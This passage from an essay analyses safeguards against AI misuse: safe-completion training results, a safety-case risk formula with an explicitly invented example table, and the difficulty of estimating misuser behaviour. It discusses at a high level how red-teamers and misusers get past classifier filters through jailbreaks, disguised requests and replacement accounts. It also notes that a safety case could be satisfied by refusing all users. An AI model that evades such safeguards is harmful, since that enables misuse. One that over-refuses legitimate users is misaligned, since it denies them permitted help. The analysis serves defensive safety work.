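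Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear. People who compared the answers found the new model's more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the old model's 30 per cent of the time. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer about biological risks, graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for o3, although these two models also differ in other ways.

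The main test used about 9,000 prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so it shows how the method handles requests people already send, but not how well it resists people who know about it and adapt. The more recent method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps more of the old approach. It refuses the same requests but makes the refusals more constructive, which helps testers who are refused without changing which testers those are.

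### Turning test hours into a risk estimate

A provider still needs to know whether its safeguards are good enough. It can argue that they are by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Shah and colleagues distinguish safety cases that rely on the model being unable to do harm from those that rely on safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical provider. Testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the provider records how many each tester completes over time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the provider adds that time to the results. These measurements would supply the missing evidence about replacement accounts, at least for testers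 who stay within the law.

The provider then combines these hours with estimates of how long misusers are willing to keep trying. If *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, the yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards reduce the risk by delaying each stage of an attempt, so more people run out of patience before they succeed. The risk that the model adds is the difference between *R* with the guarded model and *R* with no model at all. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no model uses the chance of success with an unguarded one, which must be a slip.)

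The figures in this example are invented. The safeguards cost a misuser two months, and the last three columns give his chance of success.

| Time he will spend | Share of misusers | No model | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 1.25 | 5.2 | 2.0 |

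The unguarded model adds about 4 successes per 100 attempts, and the guarded one adds 0.75. Most of the reduction comes from people who would have given up within three months. The delay has little effect on someone willing to spend a year.

The result depends heavily on how many misusers would spend months trying. If 10 per cent would spend a year and 20 per cent would spend three months, the guarded model adds 1.5 successes instead of 0.75. Clymer and colleagues would estimate these shares by asking experts, since nobody can survey the misusers.

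The estimated delay also depends on the choice of test result. For a misuser working 40 hours a week, the estimate is less than a week if it is based on the 30 hours spent finding the one serious weakness in Anthropic's final filter, but ten months if it is based on the 1,736 hours that all the testers spent. Clymer and colleagues' method addresses this by using every tester's record, including those of testers who found nothing.

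The safety case combines several parts of the earlier games, including bans, repair and the effort that disguise takes. The provider keeps testing after release and promises to fix a growing risk, or restrict access, within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left the provider enough time to respond.

But the model leaves out some ways misusers adapt. It assumes the number of attempts stays fixed, so safeguards can make people give up but never discourage them from starting. It also assumes misusers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, which rules out a new mosaic. The argument covers novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002. Clymer and colleagues accept that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can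 do serious harm. The model also has no term for the legitimate users whom the safeguards turn away, so a provider could satisfy it by refusing everyone.

### Why the games can't give reliable numbers

Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it generally better than having no model. The same is true of the game-theoretic models. They can show which way a change is likely to shift misusers' behavior, but most of the numbers they need are unavailable.

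Anthropic's final filter flagged 0.05 per cent of live traffic. If every flag were correct and the filter caught 95 per cent of misusers, the base rate for weapons requests would be about 0.053 per cent. If every flag were still correct but misusers adapted so that the filter caught only 12 per cent of them, as in the earlier threshold example, the base rate would be about 0.42 per cent. If every flag were a mistake, the base rate could be anything from zero upwards, because misusers who evade the filter leave no flags.

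A provider can estimate its detection rate by sending itself disguised requests, but this measures only how well it catches people who disguise requests the way its testers do. It also can't see what misusers do outside its own service. Anthropic notes that it can see only how the group GTG-1002 used Claude.

How much an answer is worth to a misuser is just as hard to measure. A fraudster's profit might give a rough figure, but stolen government secrets have no market price. Without knowing that value, a provider can't calculate how much it must raise a misuser's costs to deter him.

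Even good estimates would soon be out of date. Within a year, Anthropic reduced the extra computation its filter required from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, and changed both the filter's design and the models it protected. A provider that measured how misusers responded to the 2025 filter couldn't assume that they would respond the same way to its replacement.

Finally, some misusers don't weigh benefits and drawbacks as the games assume. A rational misuser would never reveal a harmful purpose he could hide without any drawback, yet some of the prompts Yuan and colleagues took from ordinary ChatGPT traffic stated or strongly implied one. The classifier that sorted the prompts was cautious and probably mislabelled some innocent users. The other users it flagged may have been angry, careless or joking, and stopping them with a filter requires no theory of disguise. Someone who plans to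 die in an attack is harder to stop, because he may ignore the drawbacks of concealment as well as penalties.
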